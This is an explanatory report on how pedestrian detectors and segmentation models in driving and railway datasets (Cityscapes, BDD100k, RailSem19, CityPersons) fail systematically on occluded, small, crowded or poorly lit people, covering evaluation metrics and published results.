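# Systematic weaknesses of vision models in urban driving and railway datasets

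## What a systematic weakness is, and what the three datasets contain

Vision models in automated cars and trains locate the road or track, vehicles and people in camera images. Developers evaluate a model on a test set of images that were not used to train it and that human annotators have labelled with the correct answers (the ground truth). They usually summarise the results as one average score. A systematic weakness is a recognisable kind of input on which the model fails clearly more often than average, such as pedestrians standing half behind a parked car. Three of the public datasets researchers have used to look for such weaknesses are Cityscapes (European city streets), BDD100k (American roads) and RailSem19 (railways and tramways).

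Suppose a test set shows 10,000 pedestrians and a detector misses 500 of them, or 5%. Of the 10,000, 500 stand partly behind parked cars at night, and the detector misses 200 of these, or 40%. It misses 300 of the other 9,500, or about 3.2%. The night-time group makes up a twentieth of the test set but two fifths of the misses, and the detector is nearly thirteen times as likely to miss a person in it as anyone else. Nobody could work this out from the 5% alone. The average also depends on who is in the test set. If the collectors had never driven after dark, the same detector would have missed about 3.2% and seemed better.

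### From image to error count

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (car, person) and a confidence between 0 and 1. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, so two people standing shoulder to shoulder come out as one patch of "person". Instance segmentation draws a separate outline around each object. *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) proposed a task that combines semantic and instance segmentation, in which every pixel gets a class and each countable object also gets its own outline. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues) uses the customary terms "things" for countable objects, such as cars and persons, and "stuff" for the rest, such as road and buildings.

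Testers decide whether a prediction fits a real object by computing the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area they cover. IoU runs from 0 to 1. Two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 60 pixels cover 140 pixels in total, so their IoU is only 0.43, below the common threshold of 0.5. A real object without a fitting prediction is a false negative, or miss. A prediction without a fitting object is a false positive, or false alarm. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of real objects.

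Testers can nearly always lower a detector's miss rate by accepting boxes of lower confidence, but doing so produces more false alarms. A miss rate therefore means little without the number of false alarms that came with it. To account for this, researchers who study pedestrian detection often use the log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine fixed levels of false alarms per image. Another common score, average precision (AP), averages precision (the share of reported objects that are correct) over the levels of recall (the share of real objects that the model finds).

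Semantic segmentation is scored by counting pixels. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) uses the formula IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the correct, wrongly added and overlooked pixels of a class over the whole test set. Large objects dominate these totals, since a person close to the camera may cover a hundred times as many pixels as one further down the street. Cordts and colleagues therefore added a second score, the iIoU, which weights the correct and overlooked pixels of each object by the average object size in its class divided by the size of that object.

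To test how far the two scores can differ, they also shrank the ground truth by a factor of 32, enlarged it again and graded it as if a model had produced it. The IoU was 75.4%, but the iIoU was only 53.7%. So the plain IoU is already an average in which small objects barely count, even before anyone divides pedestrians into groups.

Panoptic segmentation has its own score, panoptic quality, which Kirillov and colleagues introduced. A predicted segment matches a real one of the same class if their IoU exceeds 0.5, and

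panoptic quality = (mean IoU of the matches) × TP / (TP + ½ FP + ½ FN),

where the counts now refer to whole segments. Take an image with four pedestrians. The model matches three of them with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, misses the fourth and reports a person where a signpost stands. The first factor is 0.8, the second 3 / (3 + ½ + ½) = 0.75, and the panoptic quality is 0.60. The missed pedestrian and the imaginary one cost exactly the same, which suits a leaderboard better than a safety engineer.

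### Scattered errors and systematic ones

A slice is a subset of the test data whose members share a describable property, such as "occluded pedestrians at night" (occluded means partly hidden). *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts this in a form that a computer can search. Each pedestrian gets an error value e, which is 1 if the model under test failed on that person and 0 if not. The error rate of a slice is the mean of e over its members. A slice is weak if its error rate is well above the mean over the whole test set; in most of the paper's experiments, the threshold was 1.5 times that mean.

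Systematic weaknesses are hard to find because each slice must have a property that can be described. Grouping all the failures together gives a slice with an error rate of 100%, but as Gannamaneni and colleagues point out, that slice contains no information beyond the list of failures. With a property such as "occlusion above 90%", developers know which further images to collect, and a safety engineer can ask how often the vehicle will meet people who are that heavily occluded.

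If a detector missed 5% of pedestrians purely at random, every large group would have a miss rate near 5%, but small groups could have much higher rates by chance. In a group of 20 pedestrians, for example, two or more misses, a miss rate of at least 10%, would happen about one time in four. In the group of 500 from the worked case, chance would produce about 25 misses, give or take 5, so it doesn't explain the 200 misses there.

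The distinction matters in practice for a vehicle. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* notes that testers tend to treat test images as independent draws, whereas real scenes have continuity in time and content. If a model is weak on some feature in one scene, it will probably be weak on it in the next. If it misses a pedestrian because of a dark coat, running the same model again half a second later may not help much, because the pedestrian is still wearing the coat.

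A weak slice does not by itself show what causes the weakness, though. The Lamarr Institute's researchers placed a simulated pedestrian at many positions in one street scene and mapped the IoU at each. Nearer pedestrians scored better, as expected, but the map was lopsided, so distance could not be the only cause. They suggest that location, contrast and occlusion may act together, so a low score that seems to be due to one of them may be due to the combination.

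The properties worth slicing by depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which an automated vehicle is meant to operate. An ODD can cover road types, weather and light, and Gannamaneni and colleagues extend the idea to the people a vehicle will meet, with dimensions such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. To sort images along these dimensions, a tester needs metadata, meaning descriptive labels such as "child" or "night" in addition to the class label "person".

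Such failures are catalogued for use in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The safety case for a driverless train may rest partly on the claim that the train detects people on the track. The ODD defines which people, lighting and weather that claim must cover. Good average performance supports the claim only weakly, because the claim must hold for a child at dusk as well as for an adult at noon. A known weak slice inside the ODD is a gap that the safety case must close or account for. Gannamaneni and colleagues have this use in mind and refer to standards such as ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles.

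### The make-up of the three datasets

Testers can find a weak slice only if the test set contains enough examples of it and they can pick those examples out. Both conditions depend on how the makers collected the data. The table follows the papers that introduced the datasets: Cordts and colleagues for Cityscapes; Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) for BDD100K, the American set; and Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues for RailSem19, the railway set.

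| | Cityscapes | BDD100k | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Daimler, TU Darmstadt, MPI Informatics, TU Dresden | UC Berkeley, with Cornell, UC San Diego and the firm Element | AIT Austrian Institute of Technology |
| Year | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |
| Images with labels | 5,000 fine, 20,000 coarse | 100,000 with boxes and tags; 10,000 with pixel labels | 8,500 |
| Places | 50 cities, mostly German | United States, including New York and the San Francisco Bay Area | 38 countries |
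| Season, light, weather | Spring to autumn; no heavy rain or snow | Day and night about equally; rain and snow | All seasons; varying light and weather |
| Training / validation / test | 2,975 / 500 / 1,525 (fine images) | 70,000 / 10,000 / 20,000 (boxes and tags) | No fixed split |
| Metadata on the scene | GPS, outside temperature, vehicle motion | Weather, scene type, time of day | Train or tram ride |
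| Metadata on single persons | None | Occluded; truncated | None |

Cityscapes is the most carefully made of the three datasets and the narrowest. Its makers drove through 50 cities over several months with a stereo camera behind the windscreen. They deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, which they thought required specialised techniques and datasets. They chose the 5,000 finely labelled images by hand from 27 of the cities, for variety of objects and layout. The coarsely labelled images come from the other 23 cities and are only for extra training. Fine labelling, which included outlining each person and vehicle, took more than an hour and a half per image. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels.

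All images from a given city are in the same part of the split, so a model is not tested on streets it was trained on. Because the images were selected by hand, they do not show street scenes at their natural frequency, and an error rate on them is not an estimate of misses per kilometre.

Cordts and colleagues, who made the dataset, effectively ran a first slice analysis. They trained a network on the 500 validation images and compared its scores on subsets of the test set. City size and location made less than 1.5 percentage points of difference, but images from the end of the year scored 3.8 points better than the test set as a whole. They suspected the soft light of cloudy autumn days. The images have no label for sunshine, so they used the outside temperature as a stand-in for cloud. Images taken in cold weather scored 4.5 points better, while those taken in warm weather scored 0.9 points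 worse. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is indirect.

Cityscapes is suited to studying crowded streets because its images contain seven people on average. Its stereo images also provide distances, and the benchmark reports AP separately for objects within 50 and 100 metres. The dataset cannot be used to study night or bad weather. Zendel and colleagues, in the panoptic paper, call its location, lighting and weather "very uniform and controlled". The original release also does not describe people's age, clothing, degree of occlusion or any other attribute. CityPersons, a later set of pedestrian labels for the same images, adds some of this information.

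The number of people available for analysis is also limited. The dataset's makers withhold the test labels so that nobody can tune a model to them. An outside researcher who wants to know which individual people a model misses on images outside its training set normally has only the 500 validation images, which show roughly 3,500 people. A slice with 5% of these people contains about 175.

BDD100k consists of 100,000 clips of 40 seconds each, which Yu and colleagues took from videos that tens of thousands of drivers uploaded from their cars through the company Nexar. Annotators labelled the frame at the tenth second of every clip. They drew boxes around objects of ten categories and tagged the image with one of six weather conditions, six scene types and three times of day. Each box also has labels for whether the object is occluded and whether it is truncated, meaning cut off by the edge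 of the image. Roughly half of all labelled objects are occluded and about 7% are truncated.

With these tags, a tester can compare day with night, or rain with clear weather, without adding labels. The training images show 86,047 people, far more than in Cityscapes, but only 1.2 per image because many clips come from highways. Slices still become small quickly when tags are combined. Six weather conditions, six scene types and three times of day make 108 combinations, so the 10,000 validation images average 93 images and about 110 people per combination. The images are unevenly distributed, so the rare combinations, which tend to be the interesting ones, have fewer.

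The labels are also imprecise. Yu and colleagues trained a network to predict the weather and scene tags from the images, and it was right only about 50 to 60% of the time. The categories may be hard to see, or annotators may have applied them differently. Either way, a weather slice will contain some images that another annotator would have labeled differently. The occlusion label is coarse as well, and doesn't distinguish a pedestrian whose feet are hidden from one whose head alone is visible above a car roof.

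Pixel labels exist only for a smaller collection of 10,000 images, listed as a separate download in *Prepare Datasets*, a guide for users of the published BDD100k models. A study of segmentation by slices therefore has a validation set of 1,000 images to divide. *Additional Context Annotation for the BDD100K Dataset* later added eleven more attributes to about 80,000 of the detection images, including precipitation, tunnels, reflections and whether the windscreen is clear. All eleven describe the scene or the view through the windscreen. BDD100k has no labels for people's age, skin tone or clothing.

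RailSem19 was made from videos that railway enthusiasts filmed in drivers' cabs and put online. Zendel and colleagues obtained permission for 530 sequences, more than 350 hours of train and tram rides, and drew about half a million frames from them. A program discarded frames that looked too much like their neighbours, with settings that favoured large views of crossings, platforms and switches (the movable rails where a track divides). The researchers checked the remaining frames, about 60,000, by eye and threw out four in five. They held back a small part of the rest for future competitions and published 8,500 frames.

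Both the selection and the labelling therefore focused on railway equipment. Annotators traced every rail and outlined trains and platforms by hand. They outlined a person only where that person hid part of a rail, so the whole dataset contains a few hundred hand-outlined people. A segmentation network that other researchers had trained on road scenes produced the other pixel labels for people. Zendel and colleagues checked this output and corrected the errors they found.

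If the labelling network and the inspector both overlook somebody in the shadow of a platform roof, the ground truth omits that person, and the evaluation does not count an error when the model under test misses them too. The measured miss rate may therefore be too low for the kind of person that networks find hard to detect.

For their own experiment, the makers drew 4,000 frames at random and divided them into 3,000 for training and 500 each for validation and test. The dataset's 8,500 frames come from 530 sequences, an average of 16 per ride, so a random draw will put frames from the same ride, with the same camera and often similar light, in both the training and test data. The results therefore probably overstate how well the model would perform on a line it was not trained on. Cityscapes avoids this problem by dividing its data by city.

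RailSem19 covers a broad range of scenery. WildDash, the website that distributes it, advertises difficult weather and lighting, and the frames show trams in city traffic as well as trains on open track. But unlike BDD100k, RailSem19 has no weather or time-of-day tags, so a tester who wants the rainy frames has to search for them. Gannamaneni and colleagues wanted to search both RailSem19 and Cityscapes for weaknesses tied to persons. They had to generate the missing descriptions with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, which makes labelling errors of its own. Only 6% of the RailSem19 frames, about 510, contain any human pixels, and a slice such as "children near the track at dusk" would have to come from those.

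## Why small, distant and hidden pedestrians are missed

The detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 3% of the visible pedestrians and 27% of the largely occluded ones on KITTI, a set of driving scenes from the area around Karlsruhe. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away, averaging 16.9 metres compared with 13.2, so they would appear roughly a fifth shorter in the image. That difference is probably too small to explain a miss rate nine times as high. Hidden people are often also distant or in a crowd, and each of these conditions can cause a miss in a different way.

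### How a detector loses a person

A detector's network reduces the image in several steps to coarser grids, with each cell summarising a larger patch of the image. In many networks, the coarsest grid has one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels. A pedestrian who is 190 pixels tall and 78 wide covers about 6 by 2.5 of these cells. One who is 50 pixels tall and 20 wide covers only about 1.6 by 0.6, and shares those cells with the wall or parked car behind. Many detectors therefore also use the finer grids, but these come from early steps of the network, which respond mostly to edges and textures.

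Enlarging the images helps, although it adds no information. *Occlusion-aware R-CNN* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2018) lists results for detectors on CityPersons images at original size and at 1.3 times that size. With the larger images, the log-average miss rate of an adapted Faster R-CNN fell from 15.4% to 12.8%. The miss rate of another detector, Repulsion Loss, fell from 13.2% to 11.6% on the standard subset and from 56.9% to 55.3% on heavily occluded people. These are reductions of about an eighth and only about 3%, as one would expect if hidden body parts make heavily occluded people harder to detect than low resolution does.

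People who appear small in the image are also harder to locate accurately enough to count as detected. If a predicted box is 7 pixels too far to the left, the IoU is still 0.84 for a person 78 pixels wide. For a person 20 pixels wide, it is 0.48, so the result counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector found someone there.

When a parked car hides a person's legs, the detector has less evidence and usually reports lower confidence. Song (2023) notes in *Optimal Proposal Learning for Deployable End to End Pedestrian Detection* that small or heavily occluded pedestrians rarely reach the confidence of easy ones. The detector may well produce a box for such a person, which the confidence threshold then removes. Placing the box correctly is also harder, because the expected box in CityPersons covers the whole body, including the part behind the car. A detector that boxes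 only the visible upper 45% of a person gets an IoU of 0.45, which is too low to count as a detection.

To handle hidden body parts, Zhang and colleagues' detector divides each candidate region into five parts, estimates how visible each one is, and gives the hidden ones less weight.

The third way a detector can miss a person is by deleting their box after the network has run. A detector usually produces many overlapping boxes for the same person. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit (often 0.5), and repeats this with the boxes that remain. It cannot distinguish two boxes on one person from two boxes on two people. Suppose one friend stands partly behind another, and their boxes are each 80 pixels wide and offset by 25 pixels horizontally. The boxes share 55 of the 105 pixels that they cover in width,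 so their IoU is 0.52, and a limit of 0.5 deletes the box with the lower confidence. If the offset were 30 pixels, the IoU would be 0.45 and the detector would keep both boxes.

A limit of 0.6 would keep the second friend's box, but it would also leave duplicate boxes on people who are alone. Such overlaps are common in city streets. Zhang and colleagues cite a count in which other pedestrians partly hide 48.8% of the pedestrians in CityPersons. They trained their network to place all its boxes for one person close together, so that fewer stray boxes fall between neighbours. Together with the weighting of body parts, this lowered the log-average miss rate from 12.5% to 11.0% on the standard subset, and from 54.5% to 51.3% on heavily occluded people.

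Some newer detectors do not need the clean-up step because they are trained to output one box per person. According to Song, this leaves the network with fewer positive examples from which to learn the hard cases. Errors in crowds also have causes other than the clean-up step. In example images from *DensePed-Lite* (2026), which presents a lightweight detector for dense crowds, the network's internal response to several neighbours merges into a single blob, so there may never have been a second box to delete.

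### CityPersons and its score

CityPersons, published in 2017, adds person boxes to the 5,000 finely labelled Cityscapes images. It contains about 35,000 people and 13,000 "ignore" regions, where detections do not affect the score. Each person has one box for the whole body and one for the visible part. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) describes how the full box was made. Annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, guessing the position of anything hidden. A program then put a box around the line, always 0.41 times as wide as it was tall. A person's visibility is the area of the visible box divided by that of the full box.

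Researchers use this number to divide the pedestrians into subsets. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) gives their definitions and collects the published scores of ten detectors from 2018 to 2022, though not every detector has a score on every subset.

| Subset | Visibility | Log-average miss rate, best to worst detector |
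|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 65% or more | 8.7% to 11.0% |
| Bare | 90% or more | 5.8% to 7.3% |
| Partial | 65% to 90% | 8.0% to 13.4% |
| Heavy | below 65% | 32.6% to 53.3% |

All four subsets contain only people at least 50 pixels tall. An adult appears that tall at roughly 85 metres, so these scores don't measure detection of anyone farther away. Researchers usually rank detectors on the "reasonable" subset, which combines "bare" and "partial".

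The nine levels of false alarms behind the log-average miss rate are 0.01, 0.018, 0.032, 0.056, 0.1, 0.18, 0.32, 0.56 and 1 per image. For each level the tester sets the confidence threshold so that the detector produces at most that many, and measures the miss rate MR. The score is then:

log-average miss rate = exp( (ln MR₁ + ln MR₂ + … + ln MR₉) / 9 ).

The log-average miss rate is useful for comparing detectors, but it is not the probability that a car overlooks a pedestrian. Suppose a detector's miss rates at the nine settings are 24, 20, 16, 13, 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4%, which gives a log-average miss rate of 10%. A car uses only one of these settings. The strictest misses 24% of pedestrians and, at ten images per second, produces one false detection every ten seconds, while the most lenient misses 4% but produces ten false detections every second.

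Each detector in the collection with scores on both subsets did roughly four to five times worse on "heavy" than on "reasonable". The gap narrowed between 2018, when Repulsion Loss scored 10.9% on "reasonable" and 52.9% on "heavy", and 2022, when F2DNet, the best of the ten, scored 8.7% and 32.6%. Some of the apparent progress may come from differences in which people were included. *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection* (2024) notes that some "heavy" scores cover people who are 0 to 65% visible and others only those who are 20 to 65% visible. Leaving out the least visible people improves the score of the same detector. Gilroy and colleagues give a third definition of heavy occlusion in CityPersons, 35 to 75% occluded, and found that other datasets use different thresholds.

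It is hard to tell how far the best detectors have narrowed the gap since 2022. Wizwand's leaderboard *Pedestrian Detection on CityPersons highly occluded (HO)* ranks PedesFormer first, with a miss rate of 36.9%. The leaderboard probably covers the same pedestrians as the "heavy" set in the older collection, because CSP scores 49.3% on both. But F2DNet had already reported a lower miss rate, 32.6%, and the leaderboard may be missing newer results too. Its dates can't be used to track progress either, because it lists both PedesFormer and CSP, a detector from 2019, under January 2026.

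### The people right in front of the car

Feifel and colleagues object to the standard "Reasonable" subset because it leaves out some people who are directly in front of the car and includes many who are far away on the pavement. The paper first appeared in 2022 and was posted again in 2025, so its detectors are several years old, but the objection does not depend on them.

They attribute this to the limited information that the two boxes and a pixel height give about a person. The fixed width of the full box may contribute. Someone standing sideways with legs together may be only a quarter as wide as they are tall. The visible box then covers 61% of the full one, and the person falls outside the "reasonable" subset even though nothing hides them.

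Feifel and colleagues replaced the boxes with the pixel labels of Cityscapes, which identify each person's pixels. If a person's own pixels fill less than 60% of the full box, that person is a candidate for occlusion. Further thresholds divide the candidates into those hidden by the surroundings (a car, a sign or the edge of the image), those hidden by other people, and ambiguous cases involving both. Everyone else is clearly visible and belongs to the foreground or the background, depending on whether emergency braking could still stop the car in time.

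The calculation for 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, goes as follows. The system needs 0.4 seconds to process an image, during which the car travels 3.3 metres. Braking takes v² / (2μg) = 8.33² / (2 × 0.3 × 9.81) = 11.8 metres, where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g the acceleration of gravity. Rounded up, that makes 4 and 12 metres. They add a margin of 2 metres, and 4 metres for the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car, since they measure from the rear axle:

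4 + 12 + 2 + 4 = 22 metres.

In Cityscapes images, a person 1.7 metres tall at this distance is about 190 pixels high. Clearly visible people at least this many pixels high make up the foreground, which Feifel and colleagues treat as the safety-critical group.

A friction of 0.3 is cautious, since it corresponds to a slippery road, but the assumed speed is less cautious. At 50 km/h, the usual limit in German towns, the same formula gives a braking distance of 45 metres, and a person that far away is only about 93 pixels high. Many people in the "background" would then be within braking distance. Because foreground is defined by height in pixels, a child 1.1 metres tall counts as foreground only within about 14 metres.

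Of the 2,549 people in the evaluation, 348 are in the foreground and 1,269 in the background. The surroundings hide 364, other people hide 438, and 130 are ambiguous. Nearly four clearly visible people are in the background for each one in the foreground, so a score on the "reasonable" subset mostly measures how well a model detects people whom the car isn't about to hit.

Feifel and colleagues also sorted the false alarms into three types. A scale error is a box centred on a real person but the wrong size. A localisation error overlaps a real person with an IoU of at least 0.25 without being a proper match. The rest are ghost detections, which are unrelated to any pedestrian. They argue that a second box on a real pedestrian does little harm, whereas a ghost detection in an empty lane could make the car brake unnecessarily.

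The researchers trained 44 detectors, eleven for each of four network designs. Detectors of the same design differed only in their random starting values. The researchers computed the log-average miss rate in the usual way, separately for foreground and background, and once more with the nine settings fixed by ghost detections per image instead of all false alarms. The table shows the averages over the eleven runs of each design.

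| Network design | Reasonable | Background | Foreground | Foreground, counting only ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The background scores are almost the same as the "reasonable" scores and put the designs in the same order. The order changes in the foreground. FPN-ResNet-50, last by the usual score, comes second when only ghosts count, and its confidence interval (1.2 to 2.5%) overlaps with the winner's. MDLA-UP-34 falls from second to last. A developer who chose between these two by the standard benchmark would probably pick the worse one for people close to the car.

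The drop from 3.8% to 1.6% reflects a change in scoring rather than better detectors. If scale and localisation errors no longer count, a tester can lower the confidence threshold further before reaching the same number of false alarms, so the detector finds more people. Feifel and colleagues also counted a foreground person as found if a box covered them well enough, even if it fitted a hidden neighbour better. They chose the final version of each detector by its score on the same validation images, which tends to make all of these results look better than they would on new images.

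Their last test was whether a detector could find everyone in the foreground. In 37 of the 44 runs, it could at some confidence threshold. The other seven each missed one of the 348 people (0.29%), even when they accepted boxes with a confidence of 0.01. Finding as many people as possible also produced ghosts, with the fewest, 0.48 per image, coming from an FPN-ResNet-50 run. Neither the usual score nor the new ones predicted how many ghosts a detector would produce at this setting, because they all average over nine settings and this one lies at the far end. Even a detector that missed none of the 348 people could have a true miss rate of almost 1%.

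The new categories fix one gap in the evaluation but leave another. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van ten metres ahead, with most of the body still hidden, is classed as hidden by the surroundings, so the foreground score leaves that pedestrian out, just as "reasonable" does. This may be the most important case for an emergency brake.

### Occlusion measured on its own

The "bare" and "heavy" groups differ in distance, lighting and crowding as well as occlusion. Gilroy and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of occlusion by assembling 724 images of 820 people and sorting them into ten bands, from 0–9% to 90–99% occluded, with at least 55 people in each. The images came from public datasets, many of them built for re-identification, the task of recognising the same person in different photographs. These images usually show one person close up, so size affects the results less.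 To fill the bands, they also pasted objects over fully visible people.

A program estimated how much of each pedestrian was hidden. It located joints and other landmarks, checked which were visible, and added up the share of body surface that the visible parts represent. The shares came from a rule that doctors developed for assessing burns, so a hidden torso counts for more than a hidden hand.

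Seven pretrained, publicly available detectors were then tested on finding the people. All had learned from COCO, a general set of everyday photographs, and none had been trained specifically for traffic. Average precision, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, ranged from 0.361 for RetinaNet to 0.533 for CenterNet, with the other five between 0.398 and 0.464. All seven got worse as occlusion increased. The share of people found generally began to fall clearly at about 50% occlusion, but at 30% for RetinaNet. These turning points are approximate because a band can contain as few as 55 people, which makes a detection rate near one half uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

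The two SSD-family detectors seemed to be an exception because they still found most people at 60% occlusion, but they produced around a hundred times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN. In one example image, Faster R-CNN produced four boxes, and the correct one had a confidence of 88%. SSD produced 84 boxes, and the correct one had a confidence of about 20%. A car could hardly use such a detector without a further filter, which might well remove the occluded person.

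Gilroy and colleagues tested three of the seven detectors separately on the 568 people whose heads were visible and the 252 whose heads were not. Performance declined with occlusion in both groups, which suggests that the detectors don't mainly look for heads. Similarly, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined several pedestrian-specific detectors trained on CityPersons and found that hiding any one of the body's joints significantly raised the miss rate.

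Mask R-CNN helped to label the degree of occlusion in the test set and was also one of the seven detectors tested. This gave it some advantage, which may matter because it performed best above 80% occlusion. Gilroy and colleagues reduced the problem, but did not remove it, by checking complex cases at very high occlusion by hand. The test set also can't be used to estimate the miss rate on real streets, because it includes objects pasted over pedestrians, whereas people on real streets are often both far away and occluded.

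### Twenty-one possible causes

In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) examined 21 factors in the same images, 17 from earlier research and four of their own. One of the new factors, boundary edge strength, measures how sharply a person's outline stands out from the background. It is low for somebody in a black jacket in front of a dark building.

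The researchers, from Volkswagen, its software company Cariad and the Technical University of Munich, trained six networks on a simulated dataset of more than 200,000 images, then trained five of them further on CityPersons. For each factor, they plotted the share of people found against the factor's value, counting only people within 50 metres. Largely by looking at the curves, they classed a factor as limiting if performance changed with it and a shortage of such examples in the training data could not explain the change.

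Nine of the 21 factors qualified: occlusion, distance, height in pixels, crowdedness, fog, wet roads, and edge strength in three places (the whole image, the person's outline and the background behind the person). Occlusion had the strongest effect. The six networks followed similar trends, including those that also learned to trace outlines or locate joints.

Smajić's (2022) master's thesis, *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, reports the same experiments but accepts 16 factors instead of nine. The disagreement suggests that judging curves by eye can be unreliable. But the thesis also rates the severity of each factor separately for the two datasets. The table gives the main factors apart from lighting and weather.

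| Factor | Severity, simulated images | Severity, CityPersons | One of Bayzidi and colleagues' nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | High | High | Yes |
| Outline against background | High | High | Yes |
| Entropy (variety of pixel values in the box) | High | High | No |
| Width-to-height ratio of the box | High | High | No |
| Height in pixels | Medium | High | Yes |
| Distance | Medium | Medium | Yes |
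| Edges in the background | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Number of visible pixels | None | High | No |
| Crowdedness | Medium | None | Yes |
| Contrast between person and background | None | None | No |

Occlusion and weak outlines are the two best-supported causes of missed pedestrians. Both had a strong effect on both datasets and qualified as causes in both accounts. On the simulated images, most of the networks detected people well until about 40% of a person was hidden, and detected almost nobody beyond 90%. On CityPersons, detection fell roughly steadily as occlusion increased from zero. People with the weakest outlines were about half as likely to be detected as others, although the training data contained plenty of them.

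The effect of box shape is less clear. Nearly all the boxes in the training data had similar proportions, so the networks had little chance to learn unusual ones, and Smajić attributes at least part of the effect to this lack of variety. Crowdedness mattered only in the simulation, which contained denser crowds than CityPersons.

Distance, height in pixels and the number of visible pixels should not count as three separate causes, because all three change when a person walks away from the camera. Neither account describes a test that held one fixed while varying another. The curves support the conclusion that people who look small are harder to find, but they do not show that distance makes detection harder except by making people look smaller. Entropy and outline may also depend partly on size, since a distant person tends to be blurred.

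Even the occlusion values for CityPersons depend partly on size. Smajić treated the annotations as having no information on occlusion beyond the full-body box, so he estimated occlusion with a formula fitted to the simulated people. Two of the formula's four inputs are pixel counts. The formula's average error was about 10 percentage points on simulated people and is unknown on real ones.

The networks were also fairly weak. Their log-average miss rates on CityPersons ranged from 38% to 83%. These figures are not for the "reasonable" subset, but specialised detectors would probably still do much better. The worst was SSD300, which shrinks every image to 300 by 300 pixels, so a person 190 pixels tall and 78 wide becomes about 56 tall and 11 wide. SSD300 is also a smaller network in other ways, so the shrinking doesn't fully explain its poor result.

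Results for people very close to the camera differ between the two datasets. The networks performed best on these people in CityPersons, but in the simulated images they performed worse at very short range than slightly farther out. Smajić found too few people who fill a large part of the image to resolve this difference. Feifel and colleagues wanted the evaluation to focus on these nearby people.

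Pose also affects detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, detectors missed people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, and people in side view more often than those facing towards or away from the camera. Many people waiting at a crossing have their legs together, and most people walking across the road in front of the car are in side view. Size may contribute to the effect of leg position, because a person with legs together covers fewer pixels than one of the same height in mid-stride.

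## What darkness, weather and unfamiliar places do to perception

Nightfall or fog changes every pixel in an image, so a model trained on bright, dry streets can make errors on the road and the sky as well as on people. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) used images of fog, night, rain and snow to test a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes. Its IoU was 43.1% for people, 26.2% for pavements and only 44.2% for the sky, which is normally one of the easiest classes. Cityscapes has no night images from which the model could learn that the sky can be black.

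### What changes in the image

At night, each camera pixel collects fewer photons, and the number it collects in one exposure fluctuates by about the square root of the average. The fluctuation is about 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and about 10% for one that collects 100. A dark coat may differ in brightness from a dark street by less than 10%, in which case the noise breaks up the person's outline. Weak outlines are among the best-supported causes of missed pedestrians even in daylight.

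A camera can collect more light by exposing for longer, but then moving objects blur. A pedestrian crossing the road at 1.4 metres per second moves 4.7 centimetres during an exposure of 1/30 of a second. If that person is 1.7 metres tall and appears 190 pixels high, the blur is about 5 pixels wide. At a daylight exposure of 1/500 of a second, it would be 0.3 pixels.

Glare is caused by too much light. A sensor can only record brightness up to a maximum, and everything brighter comes out as the same white. If a pedestrian stands in front of a low sun, the detail around the body may be missing from the recorded image, and later processing can't restore it.

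Fog scatters light from an object out of the camera's view and scatters daylight into it. A standard formula for the brightness I of a pixel is

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

where J is the brightness without fog, A the brightness of the fog itself, d the distance and β the density of the fog. The contrast between a person and a wall just behind them shrinks by the factor t. With β = 0.02 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 150 metres, 67% of the contrast remains at 20 metres, 37% at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. Raindrops on the lens or windscreen do something different: each drop smears one patch of the image and leaves the rest sharp.

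These changes disrupt a network because its later steps are tuned to the range of responses that the training images produced. Networks usually normalise their internal responses by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If an edge produces a response of 8 in a daytime image whose responses have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the normalised value is (8 − 6) / 2 = 1. If all the responses halve at night, a network that uses the night image's own mean and standard deviation still gets (4 − 3) / 1 = 1. Many older networks instead use fixed values from the training data, here 6 and 2, which gives (4 − 6) / 2 = −1, a value that the later steps would treat as no edge.

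*Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) presents SIFR, a segmentation model that refines this idea. Light and weather mostly affect the slowly varying part of the responses, so SIFR computes the mean and standard deviation from only that part and applies them to the whole. This compensates for an image that is darker overall, but it can't recover an outline lost in noise.

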